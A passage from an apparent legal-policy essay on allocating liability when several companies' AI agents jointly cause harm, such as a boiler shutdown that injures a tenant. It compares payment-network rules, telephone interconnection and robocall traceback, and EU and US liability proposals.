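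The model fits the tenant's injury much worse than it fits a bad purchase. A chargeback returns only the price of the goods. If the tenant's new heater burned down the flat, the card network would return at most $200, and the tenant would need a product liability claim for the rest. Injuries also have to be valued, often with medical evidence, and the amounts vary enormously. The UK's £85,000 cap works because more than 99% of qualifying claims fall below it. A $100,000 cap on agents' harms would leave the tenant $800,000 short.

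The café's loss is purely financial, so the payment-network approach fits it a little better. A marketplace could promise a fixed payment for each day without heat, and the café wouldn't have to prove its lost trade or anyone's negligence. But that payment would probably cover only part of a $300,000 loss.

Card payments are also more uniform than handoffs between agents. Each payment has an amount, a date, a buyer and a seller, and a few dozen reason codes cover most problems. The handoff from A's agent to C's was a free-text message about a boiler, and it was marked "completed" with no error. No reason code would fit it, because the transaction itself had not failed.

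Builders could standardise some handoffs and copy the chip rule. For example, every reading sent to a maintenance agent might have to include the reason for a low load. A sender that left the reason out would bear any resulting loss, as would a receiver that ignored it. Under this rule A would pay for the cold building, and a court could apply the rule by checking one field in the log. But someone would have had to know beforehand that a missing reason was dangerous. Banks had understood counterfeit cards for decades before 2015, but there will be no such rule when a new kind of clash between agents first harms a tenant.

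Expulsion is a serious threat to a merchant because few online shops could survive without cards. C, by contrast, could lose its place in one marketplace and still answer requests from everywhere else. The marketplace would also struggle to know when to expel C. Visa's 1.5% threshold catches merchants that cause trouble wherever they sell, but C's agent might have no recorded problems until it met an agent that lowered the heat to save money.

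Finally, the tenant does not belong to any network. A network's rulebook would bind the tenant no more than the companies' other contracts do, and the tenant might not have the right to enforce it.

Scam victims in the UK did better once the regulator stepped in. Before October 2024, many large banks followed a voluntary code on scam refunds. In 2023 they reimbursed 68% of their customers' losses, while firms outside the code, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, reimbursed 17%. How much victims recovered depended heavily on which bank they used, and a tenant has even less say over which AI agents look after the boiler than a customer has over which bank to use.

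## How telephone networks connect, trace and hold carriers to account

A phone call often crosses the networks of several companies, and the caller chooses only the first one. In the US, a federal statute requires telephone carriers to connect with each other, and federal rules require them to help trace unlawful calls. Card networks, by contrast, bind their members through a private rulebook.

### The duty to connect

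The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local phone service to competition. A new carrier could hardly win customers if they couldn't call anyone on the established carrier's network, and the established carrier had a strong incentive to refuse a connection. Section 251 of the Act's telecommunications rules (U.S. Code, 2015) therefore requires every carrier to connect with others, directly or indirectly. An established local carrier must also connect at any technically feasible point, provide a connection as good as the one it gives itself, and announce changes that would affect how the networks work together.

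Section 252 of the U.S. Code sets out how two carriers reach an agreement:

1. The new carrier asks for a connection, and the two negotiate. Either can ask the state regulator to mediate.
2. Between the 135th and 160th day after the request, either can ask the regulator to arbitrate whatever remains open. The regulator must decide within nine months of the request.
3. The regulator approves or rejects the agreement. It can reject a negotiated one that discriminates against another carrier or conflicts with the public interest. If it does nothing for 90 days, the agreement takes effect anyway.
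4. The regulator opens the approved agreement to public inspection within ten days. The local carrier must offer the same terms to any other carrier that asks.

The last step would help small agent builders. Every pair of companies would still need its own contract, but most could copy a published agreement instead of negotiating one.

A general duty to connect seems like a bad idea for agents, because C should be free to refuse work from agents it has reason to distrust. The duty to announce changes is more useful. C might have to tell other builders when it changes the load at which its agent treats a boiler as idle. This would prevent harm only if someone at A read the notice and saw the danger.

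### A typical agreement

In September 2022, AT&T signed an agreement with Ntera, a small Wisconsin carrier (AT&T, 2022). The terms appear to be standard, since AT&T had used the same template with another carrier, Teliax (AT&T, 2021). Carriers usually test new links together before customers use them. The main rules would translate to agents roughly as follows.

| Subject | Rule between the carriers | Equivalent for A and C |
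|---|---|---|
| Fault reporting | Each gives the other a 24-hour contact number | C can reach a person at A at any hour |
| Overload | Either may block calls to protect the network, but must tell the other immediately | C may stop its agent, but must tell A at once |
| Network harm | If one carrier's use of the link disrupts service, the other may cut it off until this stops | A may stop using C's agent until C fixes it |
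| Loss to the other carrier | A credit for the cost of the failed service, even after negligence | A refund of C's fee |
| Claim by a customer | The customer's own carrier covers it, unless the other was grossly negligent or acted wilfully | A covers the landlord's claim, even if C's agent caused the loss |

Like the shared deed for offshore contractors, the rule on customers' claims avoids most arguments about fault. Each carrier can also limit its customers' claims to the price of the service, and has a strong reason to do so, because otherwise it must reimburse the other carrier for any resulting losses.

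The tenant isn't a customer of A or C. For losses to outsiders, the agreement makes each carrier responsible for its own negligence or wilful misconduct. If neither was at fault, the agreement doesn't help decide who pays.

### The AT&T failure of January 1990

In December 1989, AT&T loaded new software into all 114 of the large switches that routed its long-distance calls. Trouble began on the afternoon of 15 January 1990. Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, reproduces an account by Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development:

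1. A piece of equipment at the New York switch developed a problem. The switch told its neighbours to stop sending calls and reset itself, which took four to six seconds.
2. Once it was working, it started sending call messages again. The first message told a neighbouring switch that New York was back, and the neighbour began updating its own records.
3. If a second message arrived during this update, it confused the neighbour's software. The neighbour then shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem.
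4. When the neighbour came back, its own messages did the same to the switches connected to it.

The switches kept disabling each other until engineers reduced the number of messages, which gave each switch time to finish its update. The failure lasted about nine hours. Sims (1990) reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* that only 83 million of the 148 million calls AT&T's customers dialled that day went through. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990), the error appeared to be in a feature meant to make the network more reliable.

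This looks a lot like emergent harm, because the messages were valid, they caused trouble only when they arrived close together, and each shutdown was a sensible precaution. But AT&T traced the failure to a single programming error in software its own staff had written, and it owned every switch involved, so nobody had to work out which company was responsible.

### The outages of summer 1991

The next failures, which affected several companies, began on 26 June 1991, when phone service failed on both coasts. More outages followed over the next week. Deseret News' *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991) gives figures from a report by the equipment maker DSC Communications and Bell Communications Research, the regional phone companies' research arm.

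| Date | Company and area | Customers | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Bell Atlantic, Washington and nearby states | 5 million | 8 hours |
| 26 June | Pacific Bell, Los Angeles | 3 million | 3 hours |
| 1 July | Bell Atlantic, Pittsburgh | 1 million | 6 hours |
| 1 July | Pacific Bell, San Francisco | 2.4 million | 4 minutes |
| 2 July | Bell Atlantic, Pittsburgh | 1 million | 3 hours |

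Accounts differ on the numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Service Disrupted by Overload* put the first outage at 6.7 million customers.

The cause was a typing error in a software patch. DSC had field-tested a major software update and found a deficiency, so it sent out the patch to fix it. In a 23-character line of the patch, a programmer had typed a 6 instead of a D. About 200 people at DSC's headquarters searched for the problem until 5 July.

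Pacific Bell and Bell Atlantic had both bought signalling equipment from DSC, so both had the same fault. The failure didn't travel from Pacific Bell to Bell Atlantic over the links between their networks. Similarly, agents from unrelated companies could fail together if they run on the same model.

DSC's engineers could find the fault because it was a wrong character in the software. Engineers searching the heating agents' software would find no such error, and neither A nor C could see both of the clashing rules.

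Los Angeles had a telephone outage on 10 June 1991, but key operations staff at Bell Atlantic apparently didn't know about it. Investigators at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, concluded that the companies could have avoided or reduced the later outages by sharing information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information*. Similarly, if a clash between two agents leaves one building cold, other developers of maintenance agents need to hear about it before the next cold night.

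### Reporting outages

Before 1992 nobody knew how often large outages happened. *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a report by GAO, the office that audits for Congress, surveyed the main phone companies and counted 1,006 outages in 1990 and 1991 that affected at least 10,000 customers for 15 minutes or more. Software problems caused a fifth of these outages but accounted for 37 million of the 69 million customers affected. A single outage in 1990 affected 21.7 million of them.

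In February 1992 the FCC began requiring reports of any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers for 30 minutes or more. A company had to notify the FCC within 90 minutes and send a full written report within 30 days. Companies reported 54 outages in the first six months. The FCC later lowered the threshold to 30,000 customers. Since 2004 the threshold has been 900,000 "user minutes", equal to 30,000 customers for half an hour, and the FCC generally keeps the reports confidential.

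The FCC also set up a Network Reliability Council in December 1991, with the heads of most major phone companies and representatives of equipment makers and customers. The industry drew up an Internetwork Interoperability Test Plan, under which companies test different makers' signalling equipment together before using it in live networks.

Joint tests are practical when a few manufacturers make equipment to one signalling standard. Agent builders could probably test the most common pairings, but not every combination a coordinating agent might choose. Reporting would be easier to copy, though the threshold would have to be far lower. One cold building with an injured tenant would never reach 900,000 user minutes, so an agency would need to count injuries or near-injuries instead of customers.

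### How a carrier signs a call

Tracing unlawful robocalls is the closest model for tracing harm through a chain of companies. A robocaller often displays a false number and sends the call through several carriers, so the person who answers can't tell where it came from.

Carriers respond with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for signing calls. The main steps, as described in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), are these:

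1. The originating carrier, which serves the caller, decides how much it can vouch for and chooses level A, B or C.
2. It signs a small file that includes the caller's number, the level and its own name, and attaches the file to the message that sets up the call.
3. Any carriers in the middle pass the file on with the call.
4. The last carrier uses the originating carrier's public key to check the signature. It can take the result into account when it decides whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

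| Level | What the signing carrier vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer may use the number |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use the number |
| C | Only where the call entered its network |

A carrier needs a digital certificate to sign calls. An industry body sets the conditions, an administrator gives approved carriers a token, and 11 approved firms issue certificates to carriers that have a token. Certificates expire, so a carrier has to keep showing that it is approved.

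Agents could use similar levels. A boiler controller might reject a shutdown request unless a company had vouched at level A that it knew whose agent was asking and that the agent had permission. But C could truthfully have given that assurance in the heating case, because its agent did have permission to schedule the service.

### The database and the traceback

Carriers must also file an entry in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. In it, they certify whether they have adopted STIR/SHAKEN and describe how they prevent unlawful calls, including how they check the carriers that send them traffic. A carrier may accept calls only from carriers with an entry, so when the FCC removes one, the others must block its calls. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 providers at once and gave the rest two business days to stop taking their traffic.

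If a suspicious call gets through, the Industry Traceback Group, which the FCC oversees, can trace it. The group asks the last carrier which carrier handed it the call, then asks that carrier the same question, and continues until it reaches the originating carrier and its customer. Each carrier has 24 hours to answer. A signature can shorten the search by identifying the carrier that signed the call.

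In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Investigators traced the calls to the carrier Lingo Telecom, and then to the political consultant Steve Kramer, whom the FCC fined $6 million. Lingo had signed the calls at level A although the displayed number belonged to someone else. It had relied on its business customer to check who could use the number. Lingo paid $1 million to settle with the FCC.

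The traceback worked, but the signature had made a false call look more trustworthy. A coordinating agent that trusts everything on another agent's card makes a mistake similar to Lingo's.

### Why signing did not end robocalls

Large American carriers have had to sign calls since June 2021. The app company YouMail estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include legal calls, such as appointment reminders, so they only roughly measure the problem of illegal ones. They give little evidence that the problem was shrinking, but nobody can tell how many calls there would have been without signing.

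One reason is that most calls still arrive unsigned. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, published by TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, found that 41.7% of calls arrived signed, with 30.1% at level A, 3.3% at level B and 8.3% at level C. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026) put the total at 44.9%.

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology, and many smaller carriers still run older equipment. The analytics company TNS (2026) found that in 2025 the largest carriers signed 85% of the traffic they exchanged with each other, but smaller carriers signed only 17.5% of the traffic between them. A robocaller can therefore choose a carrier with weak protection.

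A valid signature also doesn't mean a call isn't fraudulent. A fraudster can rent a number and legitimately get level A for it, and some carriers give level A too freely. TransNexus found that the carriers with the worst robocall records gave level A to 87.7% of the calls they signed. The *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), published by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, attributes declining trust in level A to such problems.

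In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter rules on when a carrier may use each level, more specific duties to check the carriers that send it calls, and fewer exemptions from signing. The existing duty to take "reasonable and effective steps" is vague enough that a careless carrier could argue it had complied. To fix problems with the database, the FCC released rules in January 2025 that introduced a $100 filing fee and a base fine of $10,000 for false information.

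### What agent builders could copy

For traceback to work, each carrier only has to know which company handed it the call, keep that record and answer when asked, so there is no need for a central store of messages like the Consolidated Audit Trail. In the heating case, an investigator could start with the boiler controller, which received the shutdown order from C's agent. C would name A as the source of the job and of the low reading. A would name the landlord as its customer and B as the source of the price. If every company had 24 hours to answer, the investigator could have all the names within a few days, without a court order.

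A robocall traceback usually leads to someone who did something wrong. The first person in the heating chain is a landlord who wanted a warm building, so just knowing who was involved would explain little about what went wrong.

The database shows how a regulator could use an agent registry to enforce rules. If every company had to refuse unregistered agents, C would lose nearly all its work if it were removed from the registry, which wouldn't happen if only one marketplace expelled it. A regulator could remove C for keeping no records or ignoring a traceback request, without having to decide whether C was to blame for the cold.

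Exclusion can also cause harm. If C's agents look after boilers in 400 buildings, a sudden ban in January could leave some of those buildings without heat. The FCC's blocking rules protect emergency calls, and a ban on an agent would similarly need an exception for safety work, or time for customers to find a replacement.

The rules for foreign calls would also be useful. The FCC can't easily discipline a carrier abroad, so it requires the gateway provider, the first US company to receive the call, to have its own entry in the database and answer traceback requests. If B and C were overseas, a similar rule could make A answer questions about them, because A's agent brought them into the job. A might then be more careful about which agents it recruits. But a gateway provider doesn't automatically pay for what a foreign caller does, and a legislature would have to decide separately whether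 A should.

### Where the comparison fails

Carriers are easier to supervise than agent builders because they need phone numbers, and the FCC regulates who gets numbers and on what conditions. Most carriers also have equipment or business partners that a regulator can find. Someone who builds an agent on a downloaded model may need none of these.

A regulator also has fewer things to check in a phone call. The signed file has a few fields with fixed meanings, and the last carrier can verify them without understanding the conversation. Nobody could have learned from a signature how C's agent would interpret A's boiler reading.

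The long-standing limits on carriers' liability would be the worst part to copy. After the 1990 failure, AT&T's chairman denied any legal duty to compensate businesses for their losses. The company offered them $20 or $50 for each toll-free line that had failed. One telemarketing firm told Sims that it had lost $65,000 to $75,000 in revenue. Carriers had set such limits in their tariffs, the terms they filed with regulators. In *Western Union v. Esteve Bros.* (1921), the Supreme Court had ruled that a similar limit bound a telegraph company's customer whether or not the customer had agreed to it.

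A cap of this kind makes some sense for a cheap service whose failure could cost millions of people money at once, but much less for an agent that can turn off someone's heating. If C charged A $2,000 a month and owed only a credit for the day its agent failed, the credit would be about $67.

Limits on utilities' liability can hurt people who aren't their customers. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a 77-year-old tenant sued after falling on a dark staircase in his building during New York's 1977 blackout. The electricity company had been grossly negligent, but its contract for the building's common areas was with the landlord. New York's highest court held that the company owed the tenant no duty in those areas, partly because it feared that one company could not bear claims from a whole city.

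## Choosing a rule for harm that no single company caused

The rules for card payments and bank transfers decide in advance which firm pays, often without asking whether it was careless. AI agents have no such rule, and a legislature that wanted one could choose among several designs. The heating case tests them best in its hardest form. Suppose that A, B, C and the landlord all took reasonable care, that no agent was defective, and that the tenant still lost $900,000. (If C was careless, as a court might well find, the tenant already has a claim.)

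### Leaving the law as it is

Under fault-based liability, the tenant would bear the whole $900,000. Courts probably won't change this themselves. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security.

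The present law gives companies little reason to search for unknown clashes, and the tenant can't search at all. This weakens the argument, which a defender of the law could make, that holding a company liable for a clash it couldn't have foreseen serves no purpose.

American rules on a victim's own fault can block the victim's claim, even when a company was careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists four states where a claimant who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. In Virginia, one of the four, a tenant who carelessly left a window open could lose an otherwise good claim.

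### A presumption against the coordinating agent's builder

Srinivasan suggests legislators could presume that the coordinating agent's builder bears primary responsibility. The builder would then have to pay unless it rebutted the presumption. She offers this as one option, alongside joint and several liability and proportional fault, and leaves open what would count as a rebuttal.

In the hard case, the outcome depends on what A must prove to escape liability. The tenant still gets nothing if A can escape by proving that it took reasonable care, but A pays the $900,000 if it can escape only by showing that another company was at fault. The second rule is strict liability with an exception, and a legislature that wants it should describe it that way.

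Haykel's milder version would presume that a developer is liable if the claimant shows that an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice caused the injury. The tenant probably couldn't show this, because there may be no published practice for telling an idle boiler from one that another agent has turned down.

A would object that it can't see inside other companies' agents, but it could have its own agent refuse partners whose builders carry no insurance or won't explain how they interpret a low load. A more awkward problem is that A could try to avoid the rule by asking the landlord to click "approve" for each partner, then arguing that the landlord chose them. The law would need to define a coordinating agent by what it does, for example as the agent whose request brought the others into the job.

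EU countries have less freedom to choose a rule. Article 3 of the European Union's product liability directive bars national rules that diverge from it, and Article 10 generally makes the claimant prove the defect, so a country couldn't simply presume that A's agent was defective. The directive does allow liability on grounds other than a defect, so a country could probably base A's liability on, for example, its control over the job.

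### Suppliers of one system

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report for the European Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, gives the example of a smart-home alarm that fails to alert the police during a burglary. One company made the alarm, another made the smart-home system and a third runs the software platform. The three have contracts about how their products work together. The owner can't tell whose product failed. The experts would treat the products as a "commercial and technological unit" and make all three companies jointly and severally liable.

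A court would decide what belongs to a unit by looking at joint marketing, technical interdependence and how specific the combination is. An ordinary internet provider would not be part of the unit, because the alarm works with any connection. B looks similar to that provider, since its agent answers anyone and A's agent could have gotten the price elsewhere. A and C have a contract, but they never marketed their agents together.

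The proposal is also narrower than strict liability. The victim must show that at least one element caused the damage "in a way triggering liability", though not which one. This helps an owner who knows that something failed, but not the tenant, who may know exactly what each agent did and still be unable to point to a failure. To cover the tenant's case, a legislature would have to extend the proposal by making all the suppliers strictly liable for injuries their system causes.

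The experts' reasoning partly supports this. They worry that companies could split a product into parts to obscure responsibility, and they think suppliers are best placed to control how their products interact and to agree in advance who pays. But A and B can't agree in advance if their agents first interact during the job.

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that joint liability encourages companies to settle their shares by contract. But they object that the experts' rules together add possible defendants without giving victims one obvious company to sue, so a victim may pursue a weak one. The tenant might sue a ten-person start-up because its address was the easiest to find, and the start-up would then have to chase the others for their shares.

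Another of the experts' rules would help an outsider who has paid the victim. Suppose the landlord paid the tenant, and a court held A and C responsible, as a unit, for 60% of the loss. The landlord could collect that entire share, $540,000, from either of them.

### Strict liability of the deployer

The experts would also hold the operator of some risky technologies strictly liable. They define the operator as whoever controls the risk and benefits from the operation. If one party decides when to use the technology and another continuously defines its features and supports it, the one with more control over the risk is liable. The landlord decided to use A's agent, but A may well have had more control, so this rule could make A, the builder, bear the loss.

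The experts had vehicles and delivery robots in mind, and thought smart-home appliances would typically not justify strict liability. Bertolini and Episcopo object that a smart-home application could burn down a house with guests inside. The heating case supports their objection, because the tenant's injury is just as serious as it would have been outdoors.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, proposes strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator for the victim to sue. The operator could seek repayment from others in the supply chain. If the law made the landlord that operator, the tenant would know whom to sue without a registry or a trace.

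But the landlord understands the agents least and would bear $850,000 under the capped contracts described earlier. Bertolini argues that operators can manage such costs through insurance and prices. That is more realistic for a landlord with 500 flats than for one with a single building. Limiting the rule to high-risk AI is another weakness if "high-risk" follows the AI Act's list, which probably leaves out an agent that runs one boiler.

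### A fixed split

Nobody seems to have drafted a rule that divides liability for harm by AI agents into fixed shares, although British banks already split the cost of scam refunds equally. The nearest rule in injury law comes from the Principles of European Tort Law, an academic model code that the expert group discusses. When any of several activities could have caused the harm and nobody knows which did, each party pays according to the probability that its activity was the cause. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, the parties typically pay equal shares.

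With equal shares, A, B and C would each owe $300,000, and B would pay as much for supplying a correct price as C would for shutting down the boiler. B could spread that cost over millions of price requests, and all three would save the expense of arguing about responsibility. But equal shares are easy to manipulate. C could have cut its share to $225,000 by passing a trivial part of the job to a fourth company's agent.

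### Compulsory insurance and no-fault funds

Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that a liable company can pay, but it doesn't make anyone liable. The expert group thinks it suits technologies that can cause frequent or severe harm and whose operators couldn't compensate every victim themselves. It warns that if insurers refuse to cover a new risk, requiring insurance could amount to banning the technology. A cap on liability might persuade insurers to cover it, but a low cap would leave the tenant without full compensation. Wherever insurance is compulsory, the experts also want a fund for victims of uninsured or unidentified technology, like those that already exist for road accidents. The fund would pay only people entitled to compensation under the liability rules.

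A no-fault fund like the one Haykel describes could pay the tenant even if nobody was liable. He cites the American vaccine injury programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion in industry money since the 1980s. The tenant would still have to prove that agents, not a frozen pipe, caused the cold, so the logs would remain important.

Haykel sees three difficulties. The fund would have little data for setting contributions, companies might take less care if the fund pays for their mistakes, and safe companies might leave a voluntary scheme. To illustrate the last, suppose half the buildings use agents from careful companies, and one $900,000 injury occurs per 50,000 of these buildings each winter. The other half use agents from less careful companies, and one such injury occurs per 10,000. The expected costs are $18 and $90 per building, so a flat contribution would be $54, three times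 the cost of the careful companies' own risk. If they left, the contribution would rise to $90.

Compulsory membership would stop builders from leaving, and basing each builder's contribution on its record would make the price fairer. Haykel also suggests a national system for reporting incidents and pilot funds in narrow fields such as financial agents. A fund could preserve some deterrence by working like the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims when the responsible party can't or won't and then tries to recover the money from that party.

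### Treating the agents as one legal entity

Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "problem of many hands" in working out who is accountable in large groups of agents. They compare such groups to corporations. A legislature could take that comparison literally and let the tenant sue the three agents as if they were one firm.

This would usefully change the question of fault. A's agent had the reason for the low load, and C's agent had a plan to shut down the boiler. If two employees of one heating company had each known one of these facts, the company would look careless for failing to connect them. American courts have sometimes combined employees' knowledge like this. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed it in a criminal case about reporting cash withdrawals.

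But the group would have no money. The expert group made this point about the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion of giving robots legal personality. If the new legal person has too few assets, victims will try to sue the people behind it, and if it has enough, its separate status changes little. An algorithmic corporation could at least raise money before it starts work, whereas this group would exist for only one job. The law could make A, B and C answer for the group's debts, as it does with business partners, but that would give the tenant little more than joint and several liability does. It would probably be simpler to let courts combine the agents' knowledge without creating a new legal person.

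### Immunity in return for audits and disclosure

Some proposals would reduce liability for companies that accept outside scrutiny. As Haykel describes it, the May 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813 would let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would apply when licensed professionals such as doctors use AI systems. It would protect developers from claims over their systems' errors if they publish detailed documentation, while the professionals would remain responsible.

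Immunity might make companies more open about their failures. But Haykel warns that certifiers would compete for customers, perhaps by being lenient, and that audits could be out of date within weeks. The heating agents would probably have passed an audit, and the tenant would then have lost even a good negligence claim.

Haykel discusses two narrower versions that answer part of this objection. One would cap what certified developers owe. The other would protect them only against claims by their customers, who agreed to use the agent, and leave them liable to outsiders. Under the second version, the landlord would lose its claim against A, but the tenant would keep theirs.

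### What the tenant would collect

The table shows the result of each rule in the hard case, where nobody was careless and no agent was defective. The results depend on three assumptions: A can rebut the presumption only by proving another company's fault, joint liability is strict, and the landlord is the strictly liable deployer.

| Rule | Who pays first | Who pays last | What the tenant must prove | If a builder is unknown or insolvent |
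|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | Nobody | The tenant | Carelessness or a defect, and causation | No difference, as nobody owes anything |
| Presumption against the coordinating agent's builder | A, $900,000 | A | A's agent coordinated the job that caused the injury | A still pays for B or C; if A fails, the tenant gets nothing unless A was insured |
| Joint and several strict liability | Whichever of A, B and C the tenant sues | All three, in shares set by a court | The agents formed one system, which caused the injury | The other builders cover its share |
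| Strict liability of the deployer | The landlord, $900,000 | The landlord, $850,000; A and C share the rest under their contracts | The landlord's use of agents caused the injury | The tenant is still paid; the landlord may recover less |
| Fixed split | A, B and C, $300,000 each | The same | Each agent took part | The tenant loses $300,000 for each missing builder |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer of whoever is liable | Its customers, through premiums | Whatever the liability rule requires | Covers insolvency; an unknown builder requires a backup fund |
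| No-fault fund | The fund | The companies that contribute | Agents caused an injury that the fund covers | The fund still pays |
| One legal entity | The group, if it has assets | Its members, if the law makes them liable | The agents acted as a group that, with its combined knowledge, was careless | Depends on the group's assets and the other members |
| Immunity for audited builders | Nobody | The tenant | For a certified builder, no proof is enough; otherwise, fault or a defect | No difference |

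Few of these rules would let the café recover its $300,000. The expert group notes that strict liability typically covers physical harm, not purely financial loss. A fund could cover lost trade, but would probably need a low limit on payouts to remain affordable.

### Incentives, costs and small builders

If builders split strict liability equally, each would have only a weak incentive to be careful, because it would pay for only a share of the harm it could prevent. Holmström identified this problem in teams. A flat contribution to a fund would weaken the incentive further, because each builder would pay the same amount however careful it was.

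Under the presumption, A bears the whole loss. To reduce that loss, it could pay C to make C's agent safer, or have its own agent choose only maintenance agents with suitable safeguards. A strictly liable landlord has a similar motive but fewer options, mainly switching to a better coordinating agent. The presumption is far from perfect, since C has no reason of its own to look for clashes, but it puts the loss on the company that decides how the agents are combined.

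Administrative costs depend mainly on how much the parties have to argue about. Bertolini expects that victims would largely not need special rules on disclosure and presumptions under strict liability. The landlord or A would still need the logs to recover money from others, so some of the expense would move to a later dispute. Bertolini and Episcopo point out that even a victim with full access to the logs needs an expert to interpret them, which discourages small claims. A tenant whose only loss was having to spend a cold night in a hotel would do much better with a fund that paid a standard amount.

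Joint strict liability would be hardest on small builders. B might earn a fraction of a cent for each price it supplies and owe $900,000 for one that was correct. The presumption would protect B and C from the tenant's claim in the hard case, but A could pass some of the risk back to them by requiring them to carry insurance or sign an indemnity. The presumption would expose a small company that builds coordinating agents, which might be unable to do business without affordable insurance.

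Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host and deploy the models. That fits harm caused by a model's own behaviour, but in the heating case the laboratory didn't choose the combination of agents or the rule about idle boilers. A developer that gives away an open-weight model also can't spread the cost of liability among its users by raising the price.

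Rules aimed at the coordinating agent's builder or the deployer avoid this problem. If the landlord had built the coordinating agent from a downloaded model, the presumption would apply to the landlord. The EU directive similarly counts someone who develops a product for their own use as its manufacturer.

For injuries caused by a chain of agents, the presumption combined with compulsory insurance looks like the best of these rules. The tenant could find A through the landlord, and wouldn't need to identify B or C or wait for the companies to settle their shares. But no country appears to have tried it, so any estimate of what the insurance would cost is a guess.

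### When strangers' agents meet in a market

Most of these rules apply only when there is a coordinator, a system or a single deployer. The thousand heating agents that overload the grid have none of these. Treating them as one firm wouldn't make sense either, since they share no goal and may never have exchanged a message.

Suppose the overload costs other people $600,000. Under strict liability for deployers, each of the thousand landlords would owe $600, which is less than the legal fees to collect it. A fund could work better, financed by a charge on load moved to the crowded hour. Each agent moved 6 kW, so $100 per kW would cover the loss. The grid operator could calculate the charge from the meters without knowing whether an agent or a person had moved the load. If the operator announced a higher price for that hour beforehand, some agents would choose another hour, which might prevent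 the overload.

In other markets, the company that runs the marketplace could take on this role. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in controlled markets, separate from the open internet and critical infrastructure, with human checks before their actions affect real systems. If an operator sets the rules and can see every participant, it would be reasonable to hold it liable, or at least to have it collect contributions to a fund. The two booksellers' pricing programs both set prices on Amazon, which could have limited sudden price rises. The open web has no such operator, so a public fund may be the only realistic way to compensate people harmed by agents there.

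### What the European Union has done

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The directive built on national fault-based law, so it wouldn't have helped the tenant if everyone had been careful.

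The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) argues that the proposal was already in trouble when the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris just before the announcement. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

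Bertolini had warned that withdrawal would leave each country to develop its own rules, though he thought adopting the proposal unchanged would be even worse. Germany already has special legislation on automated driving. A company selling agents across Europe could therefore face one product liability regime and up to 27 sets of rules on everything else.

Under Article 8(5) of the product liability directive, a member state may use or create a compensation scheme for people who can't get compensation because nobody is liable under the directive, or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. These schemes should preferably not use public money. When a builder can't be found, Article 8(3) makes a distributor liable if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

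Both provisions cover only damage from defective products. They could help a tenant injured by a defective agent from a vanished company, but not one injured by three agents with no defects. To compensate the second tenant, a country would need a separate scheme under its own law.

### What American legislators have proposed

Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. It appears not to have passed a general AI liability law by early December, and any bills still pending when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

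Several of the proposals would affect who can sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law over defects such as unsafe designs and missing warnings. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Senate negotiators have discussed a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

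A bipartisan House draft bill from June 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would restrict state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Ordinary negligence law probably doesn't target model development. A state presumption against the builders of coordinating agents might also survive, because A builds its agent on a model but doesn't develop the model, though A would surely dispute that the presumption survives.

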